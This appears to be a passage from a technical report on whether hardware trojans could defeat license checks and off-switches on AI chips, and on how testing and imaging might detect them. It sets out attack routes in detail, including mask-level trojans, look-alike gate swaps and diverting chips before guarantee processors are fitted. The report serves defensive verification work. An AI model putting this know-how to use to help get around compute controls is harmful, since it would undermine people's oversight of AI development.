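| Using a license twice | A new random number for each license |
| Running work only on paths that no block controls | An audit of the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path |
| Disturbing the voltage or firing a laser to make the check fail | Thousands of separate circuits, random timing, detectors |
| Editing the circuits of a finished chip | Thousands of edits per chip, very small features, security circuits beside essential ones |
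| Reading secrets out of the chip | Public-key cryptography, which needs no secret on the chip |
| Breaking the cryptography | Several algorithms, some of them resistant to quantum computers |
| A backdoor added in design or manufacturing | An audit of the final design, and imaging of a sample of chips |
| Stealing the signing keys | A quorum of signers, secure key storage, different keys for different batches |

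The quorum appears only in the last row. The number of blocks is the main defense against voltage attacks, laser attacks and edits to finished chips. Petrie relies on auditing and imaging to defend against a backdoor added at the factory, and designers of any sensitive chip could use the same methods. Petrie acknowledges that outsiders could trust the off-switch only after a detailed investigation of its design, manufacturing and key loading.

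### Editing one chip at a time, or all of them at once

Redundancy is a strong defense against someone who starts with finished chips. Suppose an attacker has to defeat 5,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks and each takes one edit. For 10,000 chips, that is 50 million edits. If each edit has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the chip, the chance of finishing a chip is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent. The attacker would destroy nearly 150 chips for every one unlocked. These numbers are illustrative, but any realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion. Petrie adds that most common editing tools, which cut with a beam of ions, are too coarse for the features on leading AI chips.

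A foundry would make its edits to the pattern from which it prints the chips. Under the same assumptions, the totals are:

| Chips unlocked | Edits to finished chips | Edits at the foundry, for one set of masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 5,000 |
| 1 million | 5 billion | 5,000 |

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that an attacker who wants to steal data may need to compromise only one device, but defeating a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions. They write that the feasibility of this depends on the equipment available and on the success rate, time and cost of each modification. A change to the masks removes most of the added time and cost per chip, because the foundry was going to print the chips anyway.

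If all 5,000 blocks have the same design, the foundry could work out one change and use software to repeat it in every block. The large number of blocks therefore adds far less work for a foundry than for someone editing finished chips.

Petrie's proposal to use several kinds of block would help more, although its stated purpose is to protect against unexpected weaknesses, such as a break in one type of cryptography. The blocks would differ in algorithm or physical layout. If a chip had five designs with 2,000 copies of each, the foundry would have to understand and alter at least three of the designs to affect a majority of the blocks.

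One variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each request names 50 that the license must contain. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. That takes around 2^25 tries, or about a year if the block enforces a one-second delay between tries.

The drawback of this variety is that such blocks, like those that use a shared secret key, hold secrets that someone has to load. Petrie assumes this happens in a trusted facility. If the state also had people there, it could copy the secrets instead of altering those blocks.

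The number of blocks also helps inspectors, because each altered block is another chance to find the trojan. Suppose an inspection catches an altered block only 5 percent of the time. A trojan in a single block would survive 95 percent of inspections. But if the foundry has altered half of the 10,000 blocks, an inspector who checks 200 at random will examine about 100 altered ones, and the chance of missing them all is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent.

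This calculation assumes that each miss happens by chance, as it would if the images were blurred. If the altered block looks the same as the original, the inspector will miss all 100. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, examined images of chips from four manufacturing generations, 90 to 28 nanometers. In each generation, they found standard cells that do different things but look alike in the images. They used such cells to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor, which is a much easier target than thousands of blocks on an AI chip.

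Dorschel and colleagues limited the attacker to swapping one cell for another from the same library, which one person with access to the files could do without changing how the factory works. They explain this limit by saying that "no practical defenses are feasible" against a foundry that can alter anything it likes, a general claim they did not test. But a state that controls a foundry is closer to that unrestricted attacker than to one person with access to the files.

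### What would stand in the foundry's way

The engineers would first have to understand the license circuit well enough to change it without breaking anything else. They would have to find one particular function among billions of transistors, which the software in the experiments on unlabeled layouts did not have to do. A state that belonged to the licensing agreement might have help, because the parties would want to study the circuit before trusting it, and a dishonest party would learn how it works in the process. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors may need to evaluate chip designs and confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match them.

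The work would also go out of date, because each new generation of chips has new masks and the foundry would have to start again. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one is launched. A trojan in one successful generation could therefore be valuable for several years, but it would not free a state from licensing permanently. Masks could also change within a generation. Petrie suggests different keys for different batches, and each new key would require at least one new mask because the public key is part of the circuit pattern. The foundry would have to make sure that its alteration still worked in every version.

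Staying hidden during testing may be harder than making the change. The obvious test of a license check is to withhold the license and see whether the chip stops. A chip altered to be permanently unlocked would fail that test, so the trojan would need a trigger. Every altered block would have to behave correctly until the trigger fired, and then enough of them would have to change for the chip to be useful. The A2 paper predicts difficulty with processors that have just a few copies of the same unit, and no published trojan has had to work in thousands of places on one chip.

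The state would own the chips when it activated the trojan, so it could take its time and would not need to get past anyone's security. It could also tolerate failures, because if the trojan worked in only half of its chips, the state could still use that half without a license.

Finally, the altered chips have to reach the state that planned the trojan. A lawful buyer would receive them in ordinary deliveries and could run them on valid licenses until it decided to stop complying. A state under export controls would need smugglers or a middleman. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a government might let some chips "go missing" and send them to a secret data center. That excuse is plausible only if chips go missing fairly often anyway. License enforcement is meant to make such chips useless for forbidden work, and a trojan would make them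 usable again.

Physical monitoring would make both routes harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an agreement under which inspectors track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility. If other checks fail, the operator can cut power to the whole building. Disabling a chip's license check would gain its owner little there, because the inspectors could still see the chip running. But the host state could expel the inspectors and keep the power on. Other governments would know immediately that it had broken the agreement, but they would then be relying on license expiry to stop the chips, and the trojan would let the chips keep running after their licenses expired.

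A secret site would avoid the inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. Petrie's off-switch is also meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. So a state that wanted to run that many chips in secret would need either one site that satellites can probably see or several smaller ones.

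### Moving the check off the AI chip

A different approach is to put the license check in a separate processor, which another company could make in another country. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, would allow this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It monitors the chip and can block work that breaks the rules. A quorum of states could control those rules, and the processor could also require a current license.

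In the version that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through this system, so nobody has to trust the chip's internal workings. A trojan in the AI chip could not simply switch off a check that runs on another piece of silicon. The guarantee processor would also be smaller, simpler and less dependent on speed than the AI chip, and its design could be public. This suggests that a less advanced factory could make it and that it would be easier to image.

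The foundry that makes the guarantee processor could still add a trojan to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to build trust:

- Publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips.
- Run some or all of the checks on an FPGA, a chip whose logic is set after manufacture. Its regular structure is easier to inspect, and engineers can arrange the same logic in different ways, which would make many trojans impractical.
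- Buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, have them all run the same instructions, and compare their results. With three processors, the majority decides.

The third option applies the idea of m-of-n authorization to the hardware. A state would have to compromise two of the three manufacturers to control the vote, whereas under ordinary m-of-n authorization it needs to compromise only the manufacturer of the license check. But someone still has to make the circuit that counts the votes, and Petrie and Aarne warn that more processors may give a saboteur more ways to disable the chip.

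A separate check is also easier to remove. In a flexHEG device, the AI chip need not have a license check of its own, so anyone who separates it from the guarantee processor has a chip that runs without a license. A packaging plant or server factory could divert AI chips before the guarantee processor was fitted. Petrie and Aarne see this as a reason to put the guarantee processor on the AI chip's own die, because the same masks would then print both and no chip could leave the foundry without one. But the foundry would then control the check again, so designers would have to decide whether they trust the foundry less than the companies that assemble its chips.

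A separate check after assembly depends on the enclosure, whose sensors would detect an attempt to open it. The device could then erase its keys or destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They also worry that a state involved in design or manufacturing might plant subtle weaknesses in the enclosure or the interlock, which they call "highly difficult to confidently protect against." Attackers would still have to open devices one by one, but a planted weakness could make this much cheaper.

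Both designs therefore rely on people, rather than the chip itself, to deal with the manufacturing problem. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain for guarantee processors and enclosures monitored to the satisfaction of all the states concerned. They accept that early devices would not be fully trustworthy, because no international body would have watched their production. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews countermeasures from design through manufacturing and finds that none gives enough protection alone. It recommends combining several and concentrating on the chips whose compromise would do the most harm.

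Some researchers want verification to depend less on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six possible layers of verification. One is built into AI chips, and the paper lists untrusted suppliers among that layer's "severe security challenges." *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world. The taps would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the matching data for checking. A trojan in the AI chips would not affect those records. But the taps cannot stop a chip from running, and they work only at sites the auditors know about.

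## Can testing a finished chip reveal a hidden circuit?

A tester can check a working chip's outputs and measure side effects such as power use, delay and electromagnetic emissions. Most such tests leave the chip usable, so an authorizer could in principle test every chip before it went into service. Taking a chip apart to photograph its circuits gives stronger evidence but normally destroys the chip.

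### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Factories test chips for manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 0 or a signal that arrives late. Software works out from the netlist which inputs would expose each likely defect. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues point out in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) that these inputs are chosen for the unaltered design, so they may find trojans less efficiently than they find defects.

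Random inputs do no better. Suppose a trojan waits for one particular 64-bit value. There are 2^64 such values, so the chance that a billion random tests hit the right one is about

10^9 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^−11,

or one in 18 billion. At a billion tests a second, trying every value would take 585 years.

Becker's trojan could pass the random number generator's startup self-test only because the test patterns never change. Dubrova and colleagues propose keeping the patterns secret until the chip has left the factory. The user or a trusted third party would then load a key that determines the patterns, or a remote server would send new ones for each test. This works against trojans that are always active but hardly helps against those that wait for a trigger.

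### Test programs aimed at rare events

Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on conditions that an attacker might choose. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, developed a way to do this for processors bought off the shelf, where the buyer has neither the design nor a reference chip. Processors that run the same instructions share many rare internal events, such as a misaligned memory access, even if different companies designed them. An open-source processor can therefore guide the testing of a closed one:

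1. Ordinary programs run on a simulation of the open processor, which records how often each internal signal changes.
2. Software traces each rare signal back to the instructions that affect it, and a language model describes the event in words.
3. The model writes a program meant to cause the event. If the program fails in simulation, the model gets the error report and tries again.
4. The buyer runs the successful programs on the closed processor.

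This produced about 500 programs covering 368 events. Hasan and colleagues then ran some of these programs on two other open-source processors, which stood in for closed ones. They looked at signals that were in their less common state, or changed value, at most 5 percent of the time. The programs triggered 253 of 304 such events (about 83 percent) on one processor and 86 of 101 (about 85 percent) on the other. For triggers that need a sequence of events, coverage on the first processor ranged from about 60 percent in the unit that fetches instructions to nearly 100 percent in the units that decode them and do arithmetic. The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. Its programs were often too short and repetitive to cause the harder events, and a current model would probably do better.

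Even so, an event can meet the 5 percent definition of rare and still be far more common than a single 64-bit value. The events on the list include division by zero, which was also A2's trigger, but a program that divides by zero only once would not set A2 off. Hasan and colleagues could also watch the internal signals because they ran everything in simulation. The owner of a closed chip cannot, and would discover a trojan only if its payload changed something that the test checks. To test a license check, the owner would have to let the license run out after each program and confirm that the chip stopped.

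### Comparing power, delay and emissions

Even when a trojan is dormant, its transistors leak a little current, and its connection to an existing wire slows the signal on that wire. A tester can therefore find the trojan without triggering it by measuring these effects, if the tester knows what the measurements would be on an unaltered chip.

Agrawal and colleagues (2007) proposed measuring a few chips, taking them apart to confirm that they are genuine, and using the measurements as a fingerprint to check the rest. In simulations of power use, the method found trojans 0.01 to 0.1 percent the size of the main circuit. They wrote that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how companies design chips. Eight years later, Dubrova and colleagues gave the same range as the typical limit.

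A foundry attack makes it hard to find a trojan-free chip to use as a reference. If the trojan is in the masks, every chip made from them contains it, so comparing even a thousand of them with each other won't reveal it. The tester needs another reference, such as a few chips that inspectors have taken apart, or a simulation accurate enough to predict the real chip's power use.

Normal manufacturing variation adds to the difficulty. Transistors never come out exactly alike, so two honest chips differ in power and speed. *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection* (2019) calls this the "main enemy" of power testing. To see why, suppose honest chips vary in power with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and a trojan adds 0.01 percent. A tester who wants the average difference between altered and unaltered chips to be three times its standard error needs

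n = 2 × 3² × (1 / 0.01)² = 180,000

chips in each group. Nobody who doubts the foundry has 180,000 chips from it that are known to be unaltered. Reda and colleagues (2014) blame the same variation, together with the growing size of chips, for the falling sensitivity of traditional tests to small trojans. The A2 trigger drew less power than the normal fluctuation of a single chip running a single program.

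Testers can avoid some of this variation by comparing one part of a chip with another, since neighboring circuits tend to vary together. AI chips suit this approach because they repeat the same units many times. The comparison fails if the foundry changed every copy in the same way. But if a foundry altered only a bare majority of the security blocks in Petrie's off-switch, testers would have thousands of unaltered blocks on the same die to compare them with.

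### Machine-learning detectors

Many recent detectors use machine learning to find patterns in the measurements. Researchers usually test them on sample trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection, using a reprogrammable FPGA instead of a custom chip. They can load the design onto the same FPGA first without the trojan and then with it. This is cheap and quick, but it removes the variation between chips that makes real detection difficult.

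*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) looked for dormant trojans in recordings of an AES circuit's power use. It converted each recording into a frequency spectrum, because circuitry driven by the chip's clock adds regular peaks even while the payload is inactive. A neural network then classified the spectrum. Across eight trojans that leak encryption keys, the network correctly classified 89.6 percent of recordings in the dormant tests, where guessing would score about 50 percent. It scored 100 percent on one trojan with logic that runs constantly and 77.3 percent on one that only changes leakage current.

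The team trained a separate network for each trojan, using labeled recordings of that trojan. The result shows that a dormant trojan can leave a trace in the power supply, but not that a network would recognize a trojan it wasn't trained on. Each trojan's recordings also came from a single FPGA. When the team distorted the test recordings to imitate manufacturing variation, accuracy fell to 88.7 percent at the mildest setting and 80.4 percent at the strongest.

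Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, train their power screening only on normal microcontrollers and flag any device that behaves differently. They therefore don't need sample trojans, though they still need normal devices they can trust. They see power screening as a stage between functional tests, which offer "negligible protection" against changes that leave outputs intact, and forensic examination, which takes days to weeks per device.

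*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes another method, which needs neither a reference chip nor labeled examples. Software sorts recordings of a chip's electromagnetic emissions into groups, and a distinct second group suggests that a trojan was active for part of the test. The method separated normal from altered behavior for four trojans in an AES circuit, but the researchers supplied the triggers. One trojan activated about halfway through 1,000 inputs and stayed active. The method treats a chip as suspicious only if the estimated share of abnormal behavior is at least 20 percent. A trojan whose trigger never occurs during the test would produce no abnormal behavior.

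### Magnetic-field imaging

A power measurement gives one reading for the whole chip, so a small local change is easily lost in the total. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) instead mapped the magnetic field that the chip's currents produce. They opened the package of an FPGA and laid a thin diamond on the silicon. Defects in the diamond glow red under green laser light, and their response to microwaves depends on the local magnetic field. A camera recorded the glow in a 600-by-600-pixel image covering a square about 3.7 millimeters on a side. Even a dormant trojan changes how current flows through the power wiring, which can alter the image.

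The team took 80 images of each version of the circuit. A neural network reduced the images to a few numbers, and software grouped the results without knowing which images came from an altered circuit. On Trust-Hub trojans, accuracy averaged 87 percent, with 3 percent false alarms and 2 percent misses. Most of the remaining images did not fit any group. Ashok and colleagues describe these sample trojans as quite large, and most published methods can already detect them. On smaller trojans that the team built itself, accuracy was 77 percent, and the method missed 37 percent of the images from altered circuits.

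The smallest Trust-Hub trigger the team reports finding was 0.5 percent of the size of the AES circuit. This is the weakest result, because the trigger lay outside the camera's view and is not included in the 87 percent average. The next smallest was 1.9 percent. The table applies the published limits to a chip with 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100.

| | Share of the circuit | Equivalent on an H100 |
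|---|---|---|
| Smallest trigger reported with magnetic imaging | 0.5% | 400 million transistors |
| Smallest trojans in the 2007 power simulations | 0.1% to 0.01% | 80 million to 8 million |
| One complete security block in Petrie's design | 0.00005% | 40,000 |

By this measure, magnetic imaging could barely detect all 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks together, and a trojan would change only a small part of each block. The comparison is rough because a tester could examine one region at a time, making the trojan a larger share of what is measured. Covering the whole H100 die, which is about 814 square millimeters, would take about 60 camera positions.

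Ashok and colleagues considered a different attack, in which the foundry uses a second set of masks to alter only some of the chips. Their method would sort a batch into groups, and inspectors would take apart one chip from each group and compare it with the layout file. If the foundry had altered the whole batch, there would be a single group, and detection would depend entirely on that one dissection. The experiments also used only one FPGA and left out analog and dopant-level trojans, so they did not test how well the method works despite manufacturing variation or how well it detects trojans like A2.

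### Reading logic states with a laser

The most sensitive published results come from a technique that chipmakers use to diagnose faulty chips. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, stopped the chip's clock and made its supply voltage rise and fall slightly about 80,000 times a second. They then scanned an infrared beam across the back of the chip, since silicon is transparent to infrared light. The changing voltage makes the reflected light flicker differently depending on whether a transistor is on or off, which gives a snapshot of the chip's logic states. Dormant circuitry responds too, so the tester doesn't need to know what triggers the trojan.

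The team looked for trojans by subtracting a reference snapshot from a new one taken at the same clock cycle. They tried this on three FPGAs, two made in a 28-nanometer process and one in a 20-nanometer process. The comparison revealed changes to a single logic element on all three. On one of the 28-nanometer chips, it also revealed a rerouted signal and a trojan that added only six gates. When the team compared two snapshots of the unaltered design, they found no clear difference.

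Testing a custom chip would not necessarily require a reference chip, because the tester could compare the positions of the chip's transistors with the layout file. Krachenfels and colleagues expect the method to reveal A2's capacitor and the swapped dopants in Becker's trojans, since both should affect the reflected light, but they had no such chips to test. The method could miss a change made only in the metal wiring if the change did not affect the reflection.

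Resolution is another obstacle for AI chips. The beam in these experiments was about 1 micrometer wide. A special lens can narrow it to 250 nanometers, enough to distinguish individual transistors in a 14-nanometer process, but the H100 is made with a process several generations newer. On the other hand, AI chips usually sit face down in their packages, so removing the lid exposes the side the laser needs. The face-down position makes magnetic imaging harder, because the full thickness of the silicon lies between the diamond and the power wiring.

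*Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) reviewed detection methods for buyers such as energy companies and found none that they could realistically use. Laser readout, for example, requires a specialized microscope, expert staff and often changes to the circuit board; the teams in the laser experiments removed capacitors from all three boards. A license authority with a national laboratory and the chip designer's help would be much better placed to use these methods than an ordinary buyer, but it probably could not scan every chip.

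### Detectors that read the design

Some machine-learning detectors examine the netlist instead of the chip. The November 2025 study by Popryho and colleagues, whose trojan-like patterns defeated leading detectors, shows how badly these can do on large designs. It used seven designs with up to 1.8 million nodes and 9.7 million connections. The three detectors had learned from Trust-Hub's much smaller circuits:

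- HW2VEC could not process the four largest designs. From the second-smallest upward, it did no better than chance at spotting the rarest signals.
- Netwise handled all the designs but became less sensitive on the four largest.
- NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49 to 70 percent. It could point to parts of the affected regions but not to the exact trigger.

Members of the same research group had developed Netwise and NetVGE, so the group had no obvious reason to make either look bad. But training on small circuits and testing on large ones is hard on detectors, and those trained on industrial designs might do better.

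These results apply only indirectly to a foundry attack, because the designer's netlist doesn't contain the foundry's trojan. Netlist detectors could help find such a trojan only after someone had reconstructed the netlist from the finished chip.

### What a license authority could learn

An authority could confirm by testing alone that chips accept valid licenses, reject forged or reused ones, and stop when their allowance runs out. These tests would catch accidental defects, wrongly loaded keys, and a trojan that left the chip permanently unlocked. Power or magnetic measurements might also identify chips that differ from the rest of a batch, which is most useful if a packaging plant or foundry has altered only some of them.

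How much a passed test should reassure the authority depends on the probability d that the test would have caught a trojan. Suppose the authority starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a batch contains one. After a pass, the probability is

0.1(1 − d) / (1 − 0.1d).

Random functional tests have almost no chance of detecting a trojan with a 64-bit trigger, so d is practically zero and a chip that passes them is still under 10 percent suspicion. If d were 0.5, a pass would lower the suspicion to 5.3 percent, and if d were 0.9, to 1.1 percent. Nobody has measured d for a trojan in the license check of an advanced AI chip. Laser readout is the most likely method to have a high d, but its published trojan tests are on FPGAs from older processes. An authority that suspected the foundry would therefore still need to take some chips apart, both to look for a trojan and to obtain a trustworthy reference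 for testing the others.

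## Can imaging reveal a hidden circuit, and how many chips must be examined?

An inspector who takes a chip apart can compare its circuits with the layout file without guessing what would trigger a trojan. Inspectors usually use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the signals this produces. It can show details a few nanometers wide, but only at the surface. Mirko Holler, a physicist quoted in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, explains that electrons don't travel far into the material, so the inspector has to remove the chip's layers one at a time. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can image only a sample of chips and must infer the condition of the rest.

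### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

In the most complete public test of this kind of inspection, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023) split into a red team that hid changes and a blue team that looked for them. They assumed an honest designer and an attacker at the foundry or in transport.

Moos had designed several chips during doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the group had both the layout files and the finished chips. The red team could not add trojans to finished chips, so it altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). If the altered file shows a filler cell, which has no logical function, where the chip has a logic gate, the inspector sees the same mismatch that a gate added by a foundry would produce.

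The red team made ten changes at random positions on each chip. Four of the ten imitated adding a gate, and six imitated replacing a gate with another of the same size, according to the public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. Across four chips, there were 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000.

The blue team knew neither what had changed nor where. It worked in four steps:

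1. Milling and etching removed the silicon from the back of the chip. The standard cells are in the lowest layer, under all the wiring, so this is the shortest way to reach them.
2. The microscope took several thousand overlapping images, which software joined into one picture.
3. Software lined up the picture with the layout file and corrected for distortion.
4. Software cut out each cell and checked it. In places where the file showed filler, it looked for vias, the vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots and which filler cells lack. It compared each logic gate with another gate of the same type on the same chip.

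Comparing copies of a gate with each other avoids the problem of the foundry's legitimate edits to the layout file, but it detects only copies that differ from the rest. If a foundry altered every copy in the same way, they would all still match and the comparison would miss the change.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
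| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced gates on the 28 nm chip. The team also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. The rate is low, but a person has to check each flagged cell, and on the 28 nm chip only seven of the 367 flagged cells were real changes. Dirt caused some of the false alarms, since a single hair or speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells on a chip with features this small.

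Puschner and colleagues concluded that inspection works well when the images are good and that it can scale to large chips. But their test was easier than a real inspection in one respect, because the red team placed its changes at random and did not try to choose gates that look alike. The images also covered only the layer with the cells, so they would not show a wire rerouted in a higher layer. Such images also do not normally show swapped dopants of the kind Becker and colleagues proposed.

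### Gates that look alike

The group at Ruhr University Bochum expected better equipment to help with the three misses. The university mentioned clean rooms, machine learning and microscopes designed for chips. In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to find out whether the problem was in the images or the gates.

The researchers represented each type of gate by the positions of its vias. To remove noise, they superimposed 50 copies of the gate and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then scored every pair of gates that had the same width but different functions by the share of vias that coincided. A pair in which 12 of 16 vias match scores 0.75, and a pair in which all match scores 1.

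The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. Five pairs had identical via patterns on the 28 nm chip, one each on the 90 and 40 nm chips, and none on the 65 nm chip, where the closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs at 28 and 90 nm are gates with opposite outputs, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs invisible inversions. The nine gate types in the five identical 28 nm pairs account for about 9,600 of that chip's nearly 1.5 million cells.

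The same work produced a better detector, which flags a gate if its vias fit another type better than the type named in the layout file. On the original images it found all 24 replaced gates, including the three the 2023 team had missed. Those three misses therefore came from a weakness in the earlier software, and the random replacements had not included an identical pair.

False alarms among replaced gates fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software misclassified bright blemishes as vias. The paper's text reports an improvement on three chips, but its results show one on only two. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the old and new methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

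A detector that relies on via positions cannot tell apart two gates whose vias are identical, so it must either flag every such gate or accept them all. Sharper images would not change this, and the group doubts that stripping the chip from the front to expose the lowest wiring layer would help much with pairs such as the one at 90 nm.

To show the consequences, Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor, in 65 nm and 28 nm versions. They replaced three gates in one and two in the other, without moving any wires, and the processor then gave every program full control of the machine. They did not manufacture either version, but they could predict how the gates would look under the microscope because the layouts used the same cell libraries as the chips in the images.

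This backdoor has no trigger, so any program that attempted something forbidden would succeed and expose it. Dorschel and colleagues say that a version with a trigger would need many more replacements and more skill. A trojan in a license check would need a trigger, because otherwise testing the chip without a license would expose it. Imaging and testing thus make up for some of each other's weaknesses. To get past both, an attacker has to build both a trigger and a payload from changes that don't show up in the images, and nobody has demonstrated that.

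The designer can also remove most opportunities for swapping gates that look identical, with little effect on the chip's area, power or delay. When the group laid out the 28 nm processor without the nine types of gate that caused the problem, the area grew by 0.013 percent, power by 0.022 percent and delay by 0.047 percent. The foundry would still have those gates in its library, but it could no longer swap one for a gate that looks identical, so a replacement would stand out.

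These findings come from four cell libraries, the newest at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike gates to be more common in more advanced processes, including those used for AI chips, but they had no images to confirm it. They considered only swaps within one library and did not check whether electrical tests would catch them. Microscopy that makes dopants visible could distinguish some of the identical-looking pairs, but they expect it to be expensive and hard to do evenly across a whole die.

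### From one square millimeter to an AI chip

At the rate for the 28 nm chip, about 36 hours for 0.96 square millimeters, imaging the 814-square-millimeter die of an H100 on one microscope would take

36 × 814 / 0.962 ≈ 30,500 hours,

or about three and a half years without a break. The rates for the other three chips give anything from 10,000 to 41,000 hours. An AI chip also has finer features, and the number of pixels grows with the square of the detail. If each pixel had to be half as wide, the job would take four times as long.

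Microscopes built for large areas are far quicker. The MultiSEM 706, from the German company ZEISS, scans with 91 electron beams at once and covers a square centimeter in about three hours, with pixels 3.5 nanometers wide. At that speed, an 814-square-millimeter die would take about 24 hours and produce some 70 terabytes of images. ZEISS also publishes an image of a 132-by-114-micrometer area of a stripped and polished chip that took 1.5 seconds to capture. These are the manufacturer's figures for taking the images, and they do not show that the images would be good enough to find a trojan in a leading-edge AI chip.

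Several inspectors can also share the work. If the trojan is in the masks, every chip has it in the same place, so one laboratory could image the left half of one chip and another the right half of a second chip. Damage to part of a sample would matter less, because inspectors could image the same area on another chip.

Inspectors could save more time by looking only at the license circuits. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would hold about 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100. If they took up the same share of the area, they would cover about 4 square millimeters.

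| What the inspectors image, one layer only | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Whole die, at the Bochum rate | 30,500 hours |
| Whole die, ten microscopes at the Bochum rate | 3,050 hours |
| Security blocks only, at the Bochum rate | 150 hours |
| Whole die, at the 91-beam rate | 24 hours |

Imaging only the blocks would miss a trojan that interfered with the connection between a block and the logic it controls. Inspectors would have to examine those connections too, and in Petrie's design the blocks are spread over the whole chip. A separate license processor, as in the flexHEG proposal, would be easier to cover. If it measured 10 square millimeters and were made on a 28 nm process, one microscope working at the Bochum rate could image all its cells in about 16 days.

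All these times are for a single layer. To check the wiring, inspectors would have to strip and photograph each metal layer in turn. Fifteen layers would add about 15 days on the 91-beam microscope, plus the time to prepare each surface. The inspectors would also have to keep each surface flat and clean over an area about 850 times larger than the one on the 28 nm chip.

At these speeds the analysis may take longer than the imaging. The 2023 software raised 360 false alarms in less than a square millimeter, which scales to about 300,000 on an 814-square-millimeter die. If a person spent one minute checking each, that would take 5,000 hours. Even if the 2026 detector removed three-quarters of them, well over 1,000 hours of work would remain. Computing time is a smaller problem because an inspectorate could divide the work among many computers. The 2026 detector took 20 hours on a laptop to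 find the vias on the 28 nm chip.

### X-rays and infrared light

If an imaging method left chips working, inspectors could check more than a sample. X-rays pass through silicon and metal, and a computer can combine images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, as in a hospital CT scan. Levi and Aeppli, who helped develop one such technique, ptychographic X-ray laminography, claimed in *The Naked Chip* (2022) that no hardware trojan could hide from it.

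In ptychography, a beam of X-rays moves across the sample in small overlapping steps, and software reconstructs the image from the way the sample scatters them. This avoids the need for a lens, since no existing X-ray lens can focus sharply enough. At the Swiss Light Source, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, the technique has reached a record resolution of 4 nanometers, which is fine enough for the transistors in current chips.

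The sample for the record, however, was less than 5 micrometers across, and the researchers had to cut it out of a commercial chip with an ion beam, which destroyed the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours and that an accelerator upgrade could in theory shorten this to one hour. An H100 die would yield about 41 million such pieces, so a single instrument would need some 4,700 years to image them at one hour each.

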